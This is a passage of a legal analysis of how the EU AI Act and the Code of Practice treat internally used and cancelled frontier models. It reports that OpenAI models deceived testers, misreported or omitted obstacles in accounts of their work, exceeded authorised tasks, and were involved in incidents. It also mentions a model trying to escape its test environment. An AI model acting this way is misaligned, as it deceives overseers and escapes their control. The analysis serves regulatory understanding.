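The Act does not define either kind of research. Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research means experimentation, analysis or research under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research means scientific development related to a product or to the further development of a substance, and it can extend to a pilot plant or full-scale production. In its REACH guidance, the European Chemicals Agency gives restricting a substance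 to qualified people as an example of a controlled condition.

Pistillo draws two tests from this, the scale of the research and its purpose. The models he counts as scientific include "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the fault safely, and models built for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained model. His examples of product-oriented work are training methods that fix weaknesses in current systems and ways to use computer chips more efficiently.

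He acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Some scientific projects are enormous. At the Large Hadron Collider, one of the groups that published the discovery of the Higgs boson had about 3,000 authors. EU data protection law describes scientific research without reference to scale, and includes privately funded work and technological development. Purpose is not a clear test either, because a study of a new learning method may become the basis for the company's next product. REACH also does not establish which test should prevail if the two give different results.

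AI has no obvious unit of measurement equivalent to the tonne. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a proxy for a model's capabilities, and nothing in the Act connects it with Article 2(6), though a court might be tempted to use it. Purpose is probably the more useful test for AI, with controlled conditions as supporting evidence. The European Commission reports that stakeholders want more detailed guidance on the research exemptions, particularly for pre-clinical research and medical products.

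Article 2(6) also suggests that the Act can cover internal models. It exempts models that a company has put into service for scientific research, and this exemption would be largely unnecessary if the Act never applied to models in internal use. The evidence is modest, since the legislators may have been thinking mainly of AI systems rather than models.

### A coding agent for the company's engineers

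Suppose the company builds its model, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, into a coding agent for engineers in Dublin who work on its commercial products. The agent is an AI system that the company has put into service in the Union, and the engineers' work is not scientific research. Under recital 97, the company has therefore placed the model on the market. The exception for internal processes does not apply because the model carries systemic risk.

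Under the intention reading, notice is due on day 4 if the company planned this use before training. If the company had planned a research model and decided only on day 100 to give it to the engineers, it makes sense to count the two weeks from that decision, as when a company later decides to sell a research model.

If the company gives the same agent only to engineers in the United States, it has not put the agent into service for its own use in the Union. The recital's rule then does not apply, however capable the model is and despite the word "always". On the intention reading, a company that planned only American use owes no notice. It should enforce that plan through its staff accounts, because giving even one colleague in Dublin access could put the agent into service in the Union.

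Suppose the American engineers use the agent to write an app that the company sells in Spain. The better view is that the company has not placed the model on the market, because Article 3(9) requires the model itself to be made available on the Union market, and only the app reaches Spain. The answer would be different if the app contained the model. The company still faces some risk from the Commission's example of essential internal processes. The engineers' work is essential to a product for third parties, so on a literal reading of the example, the company has placed the model on the market. The words "in the Union" follow the reference to people's rights, and it is unclear whether they also limit the part about essential processes.

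### A model that trains its successors

A company might instead keep its best model for AI research, using it to write training code, run experiments and produce data for the next model. The legislators considered this use to some extent, since recital 110 mentions risks from models that train other models. The Code also refers to this use.

The exemption in Article 2(6) would be unlikely to apply, even if the company called this work science, because the work is meant to produce a better model for sale and so is product-oriented in almost any sense. Under REACH, too, work on the further development of a substance is product-oriented, regardless of its scientific quality. If researchers in Paris use the model through an internal system, the company has placed it on the market, as with the coding agent in Dublin.

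If all of the researchers using a model are in California, the company probably has not placed it on the EU market. The model could then do most of the work on a successor that is later sold throughout the EU, without itself being covered by the rules for models. The rules would cover the successor when it reached the EU market. If the successor were only the old model with further training, selling it in the EU would bring the old model under the rules as well.

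The company could argue for the scientific exception if it used the model only to research basic questions about how AI systems learn. To succeed, it would have to keep the results out of its product plans. A commercial laboratory that has spent tens of millions of euros on training is unlikely to do this.

### A model built only for interpretability experiments

The exception fits best when researchers train a model solely to study it. Pistillo describes a recent OpenAI experiment with models similar in design to GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers forced most of the weights to zero, which made the remaining computations easier to separate and follow. Such a model has a scientific purpose, and using it in a European office should not change that. It would also normally be far too small to require notification.

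Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP because certain behaviour appears only at that size. Three researchers in Paris study it on isolated computers, and nobody uses it for other work. The model satisfies the purpose test and the researchers work under controlled conditions, but a training run above the systemic-risk threshold is hard to describe as laboratory scale. The model should still be exempt, because Article 2(6) contains no limit on size. Recital 97 states that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations, but a recital cannot override an article.

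The exemption is easy to lose. If product engineers start using the model to write code, science is no longer its sole purpose, and from then on the company has to treat it like any other internal model. Records from before training are the best evidence that the company developed the model "specifically" for science.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The company paused access after seeing failures that its earlier evaluations had missed. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from those failures, worked on the model's tendency to take unwanted actions without permission, began monitoring the whole course of the model's work, and gave users more visibility and control.

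The model was almost certainly part of an AI system, since people gave it tasks and it took actions. OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was testing and therefore excluded under Article 2(8). This is harder to argue because OpenAI writes that it "paused internal deployment of the new model" and distinguishes that deployment from the earlier evaluations. But OpenAI's wording does not settle the legal question, and limited access for a few employees may still have amounted to testing.

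It is unclear from the post whether anyone used the model in the EU, and therefore whether OpenAI put the system into service there. If any of the users worked in an EU office, the model could count as placed on the market under recital 97, and the exception for internal processes would not apply if the model carries systemic risk. If all of them were in the United States, internal use alone probably did not place the model on the EU market.

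In September, MLex reported that the Commission thinks internal use might count, after an assessment of each incident. That is consistent with both results, and the pause would not change either. Under Article 3(9), a model is placed on the market when a company first makes it available, so withdrawing access later does not undo the placement.

If OpenAI had developed the model from the same large pre-training run as one it already sold in Europe, the Commission would regard the model as already on the Union market, wherever the staff were located.

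## What happens to a notification when the model is dropped or reused

Suppose the developer of the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model did notify the AI Office on day 4, but its board cancelled the release on day 90 and had the weights archived. The developer now wants to withdraw the notice.

### No step for withdrawing a notice

Article 52 does not cover what happens to a notification when the model is dropped or reused. Its six paragraphs, in the European Commission's online edition, deal with the notification, the provider's arguments against classification, the Commission's rejection of those arguments, designation, reassessment and a public list. None of them lets a provider withdraw a notification or requires it to report that it has cancelled a model. The Guidelines do not cover these cases either.

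Only a provider whose model the Commission has designated under paragraph 4, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, can request reassessment under paragraph 5. The provider must wait at least six months after the designation and give new reasons that have arisen since. If the Commission designated a model on 1 March and the developer cancelled the release on 1 April, the developer could not ask for reassessment before 1 September. A developer that notified the Commission cannot request reassessment, nor can one whose model the Commission designated under paragraph 1 because the developer failed to notify.

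This has some logic. Designation under paragraph 4 depends on a judgement about a model's capabilities or impact, which later facts can change, whereas a notice normally depends on a count of training operations, which never goes down.

Withdrawing the notification would achieve little, because a model's place in the systemic-risk tier depends on the condition in Article 51(1)(a), not on the notification. To end its duties, a developer must therefore argue either that the model does not belong in the tier or that the company is no longer a provider. On the intention reading, the second argument is good once the company has given up all plans to market the model. But Article 52 contains no procedure for asking the Commission to confirm that a company is no longer a provider, so the company may not learn the Commission's view until there is a dispute.

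An aborted run is simpler. If the developer notified on day 4 and stopped on day 12, the model never reached the threshold, and the Commission holds only a forecast that turned out wrong. In both cases it makes sense to send the AI Office a short cancellation message, although no provision requires one. The message would also record the date of the decision, which could be useful if the developer later changes its mind.

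### Rebutting the presumption

Article 52 gives a notifying provider only one way to avoid having its model classified as posing systemic risk. Under paragraph 2, the provider may submit with its notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics".

In the Guidelines, the European Commission expects such a provider to argue mainly that its model does not or will not have high-impact capabilities, because the Act defines systemic risks as specific to those capabilities. The provider bears the burden of proof. It should submit the model's benchmark results or, before training ends, forecast them, for example by extrapolating from smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe anything else that affects capabilities, such as the architecture, the training data and methods, and the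 tools the model is expected to use.

These arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its training compute exceeds the threshold. Arguments for a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP therefore have a better chance of succeeding than those for one trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. Neither the article nor the Guidelines sets a deadline for the decision.

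The Commission does not accept existing or planned safety measures as a reason to place a model outside the tier. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens, for instance, does not remove information about them from the model. The provider can still rely on the filter later, as part of the risk mitigation that Article 55 requires.

The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments against the systemic-risk classification. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties have applied since the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the provider. For example, if a training run crosses the threshold on day 18 and the Commission tells the provider on day 100 that it accepts the arguments, then on the Commission's view the provider had the duties of the systemic-risk tier for those 82 days.

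The Commission's acceptance is not final. The provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, if it learns that they will, or if the decision turns out to have rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission may then reverse its decision. It can also still designate the model.

Article 52(2) lets a developer argue "with its notification" that its model does not present systemic risks. This wording creates a problem for a developer that cancels late, because the test results that might support its argument do not exist until training is over. If it sent the notification without arguments, it has no clear right to add them on day 90. The Commission could still choose to consider them, since nothing expressly forbids it.

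If the developer cancelled the model because it scored far below its competitors, the developer has a real argument that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. But if a very capable model was cancelled because it behaved dangerously, the test results support the presumption that it has those capabilities.

### Non-release as a "specific characteristic"

A developer might instead argue that its model presents no systemic risk because nobody outside the company will ever use it. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) partly supports this, because it refers to the Union market and the value chain, and an archived model has no customers. Article 52(2) also concerns whether the model presents systemic risks, which is not quite the same as what it can do. The Guidelines leave room to argue that a model with high-impact capabilities presents no such risks, and rule out only arguments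 based on mitigations.

Accepting the argument need not be reckless, because the decision would rest on the company having no plans to release the model. If the company later planned a release, that would be a substantial change and it would have to notify again.

However, the article refers to the model's own characteristics. If one company sold access to a model and another kept an identical copy private, both copies would have the same characteristics. A company can also reverse a decision not to release a model without changing its parameters. The information that the Commission asks for in a rebuttal likewise concerns what the model is and what it can do, not who will have access to it.

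Keeping a model off the market also looks like a mitigation. A developer that shelves its model after bad safety tests could hardly deny this, because safety was its reason. It could fairly argue that an archived model is different, since mitigations reduce the risks of a model in use, but even archived weights can be stolen. The argument also doesn't cover a model that employees still work with.

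The Commission would very probably reject the argument, though a court might be somewhat more receptive because of the market language in Article 3(65). A cancelled release is better evidence that the company is no longer a provider than that its model is harmless. The developer also could not honestly have made the argument on day 4, when it still planned a release. A developer with no such plan on day 4 would not need the argument, because on the intention reading it owes no notice.

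### One model, one lifecycle

Few companies will leave an expensive model unused for long. Whether the original notification covers anything they later build from it depends on what counts as the same model.

The Commission says it is hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, because developers work iteratively, using techniques such as distillation, merging weights and quantisation (storing weights as less precise numbers). It therefore treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, including later work that others do on the provider's behalf. The large pre-training run is the foundational run that builds general capabilities, and smaller experimental runs may come before it.

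The Commission suggests assessing risk more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions in the model's lifecycle. Reviving a shelved model for release would surely be one. The Guidelines describe the lifecycle as covering development, market availability and use, but they do not specify when it ends. An archived model is in none of those phases, though its developer could resume work on it at any time. Deleting every copy of the weights would end the lifecycle much more clearly than archiving would.

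### Three ways to reuse a shelved model

The table applies this approach to a shelved model that passed the threshold and that its developer properly notified. In each case the developer intends to sell the result in the EU.

| Reuse | Same model? | New notice? | Compute that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further reinforcement learning on the shelved base | Yes | No, unless the Commission had accepted a rebuttal | The original run plus all later training |
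| A smaller model distilled from the shelved one | Unclear | Only if it is a separate model and its own total passes the threshold | Its own training and any private data generated for it, but not the parent's training |
| A fresh pre-training run that borrows only lessons | No | Yes, if its own total will pass the threshold | The new run, starting from zero |

**Further reinforcement learning.** Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its better answers. Suppose a developer has its archived 200-billion-parameter model generate 5 trillion tokens of attempted solutions, then trains it on the best 1 trillion. Generating the attempts takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP and training on the selected ones about 1.2 × 10^24, which raises the total from 3.6 × 10^25 to roughly 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The Guidelines have no separate rule for reinforcement learning, but they count the compute used to generate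 synthetic data that is later discarded, and the same reasoning applies to discarded attempts.

The developer does not have to notify again, because the model crossed the threshold only once and the developer reported it. No rule requires the developer to update the figure either, though doing so would be sensible. But if the Commission had accepted a rebuttal because the model was weak, training meant to make the model much stronger would be a substantial change, and the developer would have to notify again as soon as it knew the change was coming.

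Releasing a shelved model places the whole model on the market, so the technical documentation has to cover its original training and testing. A developer that archives a model should keep those records with the weights.

If a smaller model distilled from an unreleased one counts as the same model, it also falls in the systemic-risk tier, and selling it would put the original on the market. If it counts as a separate model, its own compute determines whether it falls in that tier, and the original remains unreleased.

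The Guidelines give grounds for treating the smaller model either as a later version of its parent or as a separate model. They treat later development as part of one lifecycle because techniques such as distillation blur the line between models. But their annex excludes the parent's training compute "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so the Commission evidently thinks the two can be different models. A sensible distinction would depend on how the developer made the smaller model. If the developer trimmed and retrained the parent's own weights, the result would be a later version of the parent, and the compute behind those weights would count. If the developer trained new weights from scratch on a large amount of data, the smaller model would be better treated as separate, because it had its own large pre-training run. The Commission has not adopted this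 distinction, so a developer would do well to ask the AI Office before relying on it.

Even when a new model counts as separate from the archived one, the compute the archived model used to generate its training data can count toward the new model's total. Suppose the archived model generates 10 trillion tokens of private training data for a new model with 20 billion parameters. Generating the data takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training the new model takes 1.2 × 10^24, so the total of 5.2 × 10^24 is below the threshold. If the archived model had generated 30 trillion tokens and the developer had kept only the best 10 trillion, all 30 trillion would count. The total would then be about 1.3 × 10^25, and notice would be due.

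If the developer reuses only what its engineers learned from the shelved model, the next training run produces a new model, which the old notification does not cover. The compute count starts again from zero, as it does after an aborted run, because the Commission excludes compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans".

The words "by humans" may be hard to apply if the shelved model itself does the research for its successor. If it designs the training method and runs the experiments with little supervision, humans are no longer the only ones learning the lessons. The Commission's general rule counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, which could include the compute used for that work. The Guidelines give no example of this, and a developer could reasonably argue that research should be treated the same whether a human or a model does it.

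### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the launch. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a similar account in The New York Times.

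These are poor grounds for a rebuttal, because exceeding instructions and misreporting work do not make a model less capable, and OpenAI held this model back as a safety measure.

OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). In between, it briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it after cutting off their internet access. Neither Rai nor Bloomberg reports whether OpenAI kept the base of GPT-6.1 Astra for further training, or whether GPT-6.2 Astra is built on it.

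Fifty days is very little time for a full pre-training run, further training and testing, especially with a pause. GPT-6.2 Astra was therefore probably built from weights, or at least a training run, that already existed in September. These could have come from the shelved model, GPT-6 Astra or something else. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. GPT-6.1 Astra had a similar fault, but this is weak evidence of a shared base because similar training can produce the same fault in separate models.

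Version numbers do not settle the question either. In October, OpenAI documented GPT-6.1 Terra in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a supplement to the safety report on the older model. This suggests that the two models are connected, but not necessarily that they share a pre-training run.

The number of notices OpenAI owed depends on which models shared a pre-training run, assuming that it planned to sell all of them in the EU and that they exceed 10^25 FLOP, as they almost certainly do. If GPT-6.1 Astra came from the same run as GPT-6 Astra, the two are one model on the Commission's reading, and a notice for the first would cover both. If GPT-6.1 Astra had its own run, OpenAI owed a separate notice within two weeks of being able to foresee the run's size, and shelving the model months later did not remove that duty. GPT-6.2 Astra would need its own notice if it came from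 a new run, but not if OpenAI built it on either of the earlier bases and had already notified that base.

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI notified the Commission about GPT-6.1 Astra or told the AI Office of the cancellation, and neither can be inferred from other contacts between the two. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report after thousands of agents used a German developers' wiki as their noticeboard. Reports of serious incidents fall under Article 55 and are separate from notices about training compute. The Commission also sent AI companies its first formal requests for information on 29 August, a month before the cancellation. One set concerned safety and security, but the Commission has not named the companies that received it, according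 to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

The lack of a public record of a notification is not evidence that OpenAI broke the rules. If GPT-6.1 Astra shares a pre-training run with a model that OpenAI had already notified to the Commission, OpenAI did not have to send a separate notice.

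## What the Code of Practice requires when a model is stopped before release

By signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, OpenAI made detailed commitments about its largest models beyond its duties under the Act. Several of these commitments apply during training and could have applied to GPT-6.1 Astra. But most of what a signatory must send the AI Office is required only if the model is released.

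### Who has signed, and what signing changes

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and the Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

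Many of the 21 probably have no model large enough for the safety chapter to matter. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Signing the Code does not give a provider a formal "presumption of conformity" with the Act, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the benefit that way. The Code's objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the Act reserves the formal presumption for harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A signatory that breaks one of the Code's measures loses its easiest way to show that it meets Articles 53 and 55, but the Commission would still have to find a breach of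 the Act before it could fine the signatory.

The Code has limited force over a model that never reaches the market. If the developer is not the model's provider under the Act, the Commission has nothing to enforce when the developer breaks a commitment. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) expressly limited the commitments to models within the scope of the Act, and the final Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. The measures therefore apply most clearly to a developer that still plans to sell its model in the EU.

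### The framework and its deadlines

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for systemic-risk models. The first is to adopt a Safety and Security Framework, a general document on how the company assesses and limits the systemic risks of its models. The framework must take into account models the company is developing or using as well as those it sells, so a model still in training is covered.

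A signatory must confirm its Framework (that is, get the company's internal approvals for it) no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission under Article 52(1) and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It must give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the Framework.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which trains a model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, plans to launch on day 120. If it notifies on day 4, it must confirm the Framework by day 32, when the training run is about half complete, and give the AI Office access about a week later. The other deadline, day 106, has no effect because it falls later. If the developer had notified ten days before training started, the Framework would have been due on day 18. Notifying early therefore leaves less time to prepare the Framework, which gives a newcomer a small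 reason to use the whole two weeks allowed for notification. Established developers already have a Framework and mainly need to keep it current.

The four-week Framework deadline runs from the date a signatory actually notifies. A signatory that wrongly fails to notify and then cancels the release therefore never faces that deadline for the model. This looks like a drafting oversight, although under the intention reading the failure to notify is itself a breach.

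If a newcomer instead notifies on day 4 and abandons training on day 12, its Framework is still due on day 32 under the Code's wording, because the Code has no exception for cancelled models. Insisting on that deadline would make little sense if the company has no other large model, since the Framework exists to keep the risks of its models acceptable. That argument would help very little if the company is already planning its next training run.

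### Tests during training

Under Measure 1.2, signatories assess a model's systemic risks continuously throughout its lifecycle. During training, they mostly do this through "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, which don't have to meet the Code's full standards for model evaluation. Signatories choose when to run these evaluations and must justify their choice in the Framework. They can base the timing on, for example, elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or who has access to the model.

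The developer in the example might test its model after every 10^25 floating-point operations, on about days 18, 37 and 55. If it stopped the run on day 12, before the first scheduled test, it might have no test results. Another developer could choose a different interval, and the Code sets no minimum number of tests.

The full assessment is much more demanding. The developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must complete the assessment before placing the model on the market, and again whenever certain conditions for updating the model's safety report are met. Poor results from the lighter tests can also lead to an earlier full assessment. But a developer that cancels a model soon after training may never do a full assessment, and the Code does not require it to finish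 one for a model it has abandoned.

### The decision to proceed

Measure 4.2 of the Code deals most directly with stopping a model. Signatories promise to go ahead with "the development, the making available on the market, and/or the use" of a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. The glossary defines use as use by the signatory or by anyone else, so the promise covers use by a company's own engineers, to the extent that the Act applies to internal use.

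Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, generally by defining risk tiers based on what a model can do. It must apply them with a safety margin that allows for tests failing to bring out the model's full abilities, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards being bypassed. A model can therefore fail even if its measured results are just below the limit.

If the risks are not acceptable, or the company can foresee that they soon will not be, it must take appropriate measures before proceeding. Measure 4.2 names these in particular:

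- not making the model available, restricting its availability, withdrawing it or recalling it, "as necessary";
- adding safety or security mitigations;
- carrying out another round of risk identification, analysis and acceptance determination.

In EU product law, withdrawing a product means stopping further supply, while recalling it means taking back what customers already have. A company that offers its model only through an API can do both by closing access. If the company published the weights, a recall would be nearly impossible.

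The list does not mention halting a training run or cutting off employees' access to the model, but the promise not to proceed covers both. Taken literally, that promise might also forbid further training to make the model safe, since that is development too. The second item on the list would then be useless for any safeguard that changes the model, so a company must be allowed to continue work meant to reduce the risk.

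Measures 1.2 and 4.2 are also mismatched. Under Measure 4.2, a company needs an acceptance decision, which must draw on its risk analysis, before it continues development or starts using a model in-house. Yet Measure 1.2 makes the full assessment compulsory only before release. The recitals partly address this by allowing scrutiny proportionate to the risks at each point in the lifecycle. A company could rely on fairly light testing on day 18 but would need much more before it let hundreds of engineers use the finished model, with the amount left largely to its own Framework.

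Measure 4.2 does not require a company to delete a model whose risks it cannot reduce. The company can archive the model instead, provided that it protects the parameters. Commitment 6 requires the security measures to continue until the company has published the parameters or securely deleted them. A model is exempt from these measures if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download.

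This security commitment continues after the release is cancelled, although the company has probably stopped being a provider by then if that status depends on intending to market the model. Keeping the commitment would still be sensible, because the model could be stolen whatever the company's legal status. It is doubtful that the Commission could enforce it against a company that no longer plans to sell the model.

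### The Model Report

The Safety and Security Model Report is the most informative document under the Code. It describes the model, its evaluation results and its safeguards, and gives the signatory's justification for proceeding. The signatory must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report may follow up to 15 business days later, but the signatory must send an interim version without delay. The interim version contains that justification and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape.

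If the model launches on day 120, the report is due that day, or on about day 141 with the longest permitted delay. The due date depends on when the model is first placed on the market, which may be before the official launch. If the developer gives a European bank commercial access on day 95, the report is due that day. The developer may therefore already owe a report if it cancels the launch on day 110.

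Two of the report's items concern models that help to build other models. Measure 7.1 requires a description of the model's past and expected uses, including any role in developing, overseeing or evaluating models. Measure 7.3 requires a high-level account of the techniques and assets, including other AI models, that the company intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months. Pistillo writes that these measures "hint" at internal use for AI research. He also notes that, if the Act covers internal models, signatories must evaluate them for the ability to automate AI research, because the Code lists that ability as a source of systemic risk.

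Suppose engineers start using the finished model on day 70 to write training code for its successor. If the model goes on sale on day 120, its report has to describe this work. If the board cancels the launch on day 90, no report describes the work, at least until the successor comes out.

The successor's report may then mention the shelved model, since Measure 7.1 also requires a high-level description of how a model was developed, including its training method and data. An honest description would probably mention that an older model had generated much of the data. But no item expressly requires the company to name that model or explain why it never went on sale. The company has to compare the successor only with other models it has "made available on the market", which excludes the shelved one. Measure 7.3 covers future development, so the shelved model would appear there only if the company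 still intended to use it.

The requirements differ if the cancelled model is a version of one already on the market. The glossary treats versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards as the same model, and the Model Report must describe the versions that the company makes available "and/or" uses. If a company cancels the launch of a stronger version but gives it to its engineers, it must include that version in the next update of the existing report. If the company archives the version and nobody uses it, this reporting requirement does not apply.

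### Incidents, records and public summaries

Incident reporting depends much less on release. Under Commitment 9, signatories report serious incidents to the AI Office along the entire lifecycle. The time limit for the first report depends on the harm, and runs from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
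- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying them out itself;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

A company must report an incident even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, a causal link to its model. An attack like the one by unreleased OpenAI models on Hugging Face would have to be reported within five days. After stopping the model, the company must still send updates at least every four weeks until it has taken corrective measures, and a final report within 60 days after that.

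Companies do not have to file a separate report for a near miss, which the glossary defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. For example, if a model tries and fails to break out of its test environment, the company has to consider the event in its own risk assessment but does not have to report it as a serious incident.

The record-keeping rules fit unreleased models less well. Signatories keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards, which the AI Office can request. They must retain these for at least ten years after placing the model on the market, so the period has no starting date if that never happens. The more sensible reading is that a company must have the documents available as long as the Code covers the model, and that the drafters did not think about how long it should keep them after a cancellation.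 The text could also be read as letting the company discard them on the day it cancels. Companies keep incident records for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later, so that period can start without a release.

Signatories must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation, which surely include cancelling a model because of its risks. They do not have to collect these records in one place until the AI Office asks for them, and there is no stated retention period.

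A signatory publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. If a shelved model has no Model Report, there is no report to summarise, so the public would normally learn about the model only from the company, its employees or the press.

### Whether a signatory must report that it stopped

None of the ten commitments requires a signatory to tell the AI Office that it has stopped a model before release, or why. Measure 7.2 requires the company to explain how it decided to proceed with a model, but no measure requires a similar explanation when it decides not to proceed. The company must be able to document that decision if the AI Office asks, but the Office can ask only if it already knows enough to do so.

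A serious incident is the main exception. The first incident report must identify the model and state what the company has done or intends to do in response. If the company stopped the model in response, the AI Office learns of the decision and the reason for it, possibly within days.

Other documents may reveal a cancellation indirectly. A company must define at least one risk tier that its model has not reached. If a shelved model reached the highest tier for cyberattacks, the company would need to add another, at the latest when it built a comparable model. It must also forecast when it will have a model above the highest tier reached by any of its "existing" models, and a shelved model still exists. Whenever the tiers or the forecast change, the company must update its Framework, log how and why it changed, and give the AI Office access within five business days. The company could write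 the log without naming the shelved model, but it would be hard to explain a new top tier without mentioning that a model had reached the old one.

Model Reports for products already on sale may also need changes. A company must update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for acceptable risk has been materially undermined. The Code's examples of such grounds include a serious incident or near miss involving "a similar model". If an unreleased model nearly escaped from its test environment, and a released model has much the same abilities, the released model's report could need an update, and the AI Office might learn of the near miss that way.

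Cancelling a more capable model can also reinstate the deadline for updating the report on an existing one. A company must normally update the report on its most capable marketed model at least every six months, but not if it will release a more capable one in less than a month. Suppose an update is due on 1 October and the company expects to launch a better model on 20 October. If it cancels the launch on 28 September, it loses the exemption and has to update the existing model's report. The update does not have to mention the cancellation.

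The press reported deception and a tendency to exceed authorised tasks in GPT-6.1 Astra. Both are among the sources of risk that signatories must consider. Deception also appears in the Code's description of loss of control, one of four systemic risks that every signatory must assess. Measure 4.2 may therefore have required OpenAI to hold the model back until it had dealt with these faults. But OpenAI could comply with the Code without telling the AI Office about the cancellation if there was no serious incident and the model was not a version of one already on sale.

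### What changed between the drafts

The experts published three drafts before the final Code, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Under the first draft, the AI Office would have received more information about models that were never released.

According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, companies would have reported a systemic-risk model two weeks before training started under Sub-Measure 20.1 of the first draft. In the running example, that is day −14, four days before the developer allocates its chips and 18 days before its Article 52 notice is due. The final Code has no such date and relies on the notification required by the Act, which already has a deadline. A voluntary code would have been an odd place to set an earlier one.

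According to DLA Piper (2024), the first draft also provided for a safety report on each systemic-risk model. The report would set out the conditions for proceeding "or not proceeding" with further development or deployment and form the basis of those decisions, so a company that decided to stop would have had a report explaining the choice.

By December, the experts had narrowed this. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) applies the Framework to every systemic-risk model that a signatory "develops or deploys", but requires a Model Report only for those the signatory places on the EU market. The final Code keeps this division, which matches the chairs' statement that the systemic-risk duties apply to providers of the most advanced models on the EU market. The chairs also mention "challenging legal constraints" without listing them. One may have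 been that a code for demonstrating compliance cannot easily require reports from developers that the Act might not cover.

The experts explained why they deleted a related requirement, Measure 13.8 of the first draft, which would have required the report to match what the company used for its internal decisions. Some respondents objected that this was onerous and would make those decisions worse. The European Commission's draft gives a possible example: legal departments might insist on strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. The experts dropped the measure and instead required companies to include the reasoning behind a deployment decision.

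The objection has some force, because employees will write fewer frank internal documents if every one may end up with a regulator, and the loss would be greatest for the most worrying models. But the deletion also made it easier for a company to write one account for its board and another for the AI Office. For a cancelled model, the changes together have a larger effect than this deletion alone, because the regulator receives no account at all.

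The third draft gave the early start of risk assessment more prominence than the final Code does. One commitment's title included the words "including during model development", and signatories promised to begin assessing and mitigating risks during development. The final Code keeps this in Measure 1.2 and the recitals, so little of substance was lost. By then, the experts had also removed the second draft's numerical performance indicators. One of these was that companies should estimate, for 100% of the risk tiers they had not yet reached, when they expected to reach them. The final Code requires a forecast only for exceeding the highest tier already reached.

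The Code could still change, as the chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A short measure requiring signatories to report when they cancel a notified model, and whether risk was the reason, would close most of the reporting gap with little added burden. Companies might object that it would discourage them from cancelling. It seems unlikely to affect that decision much compared with the other consequences of cancelling a launch, particularly if the report stayed confidential.

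### A model stopped on day 90

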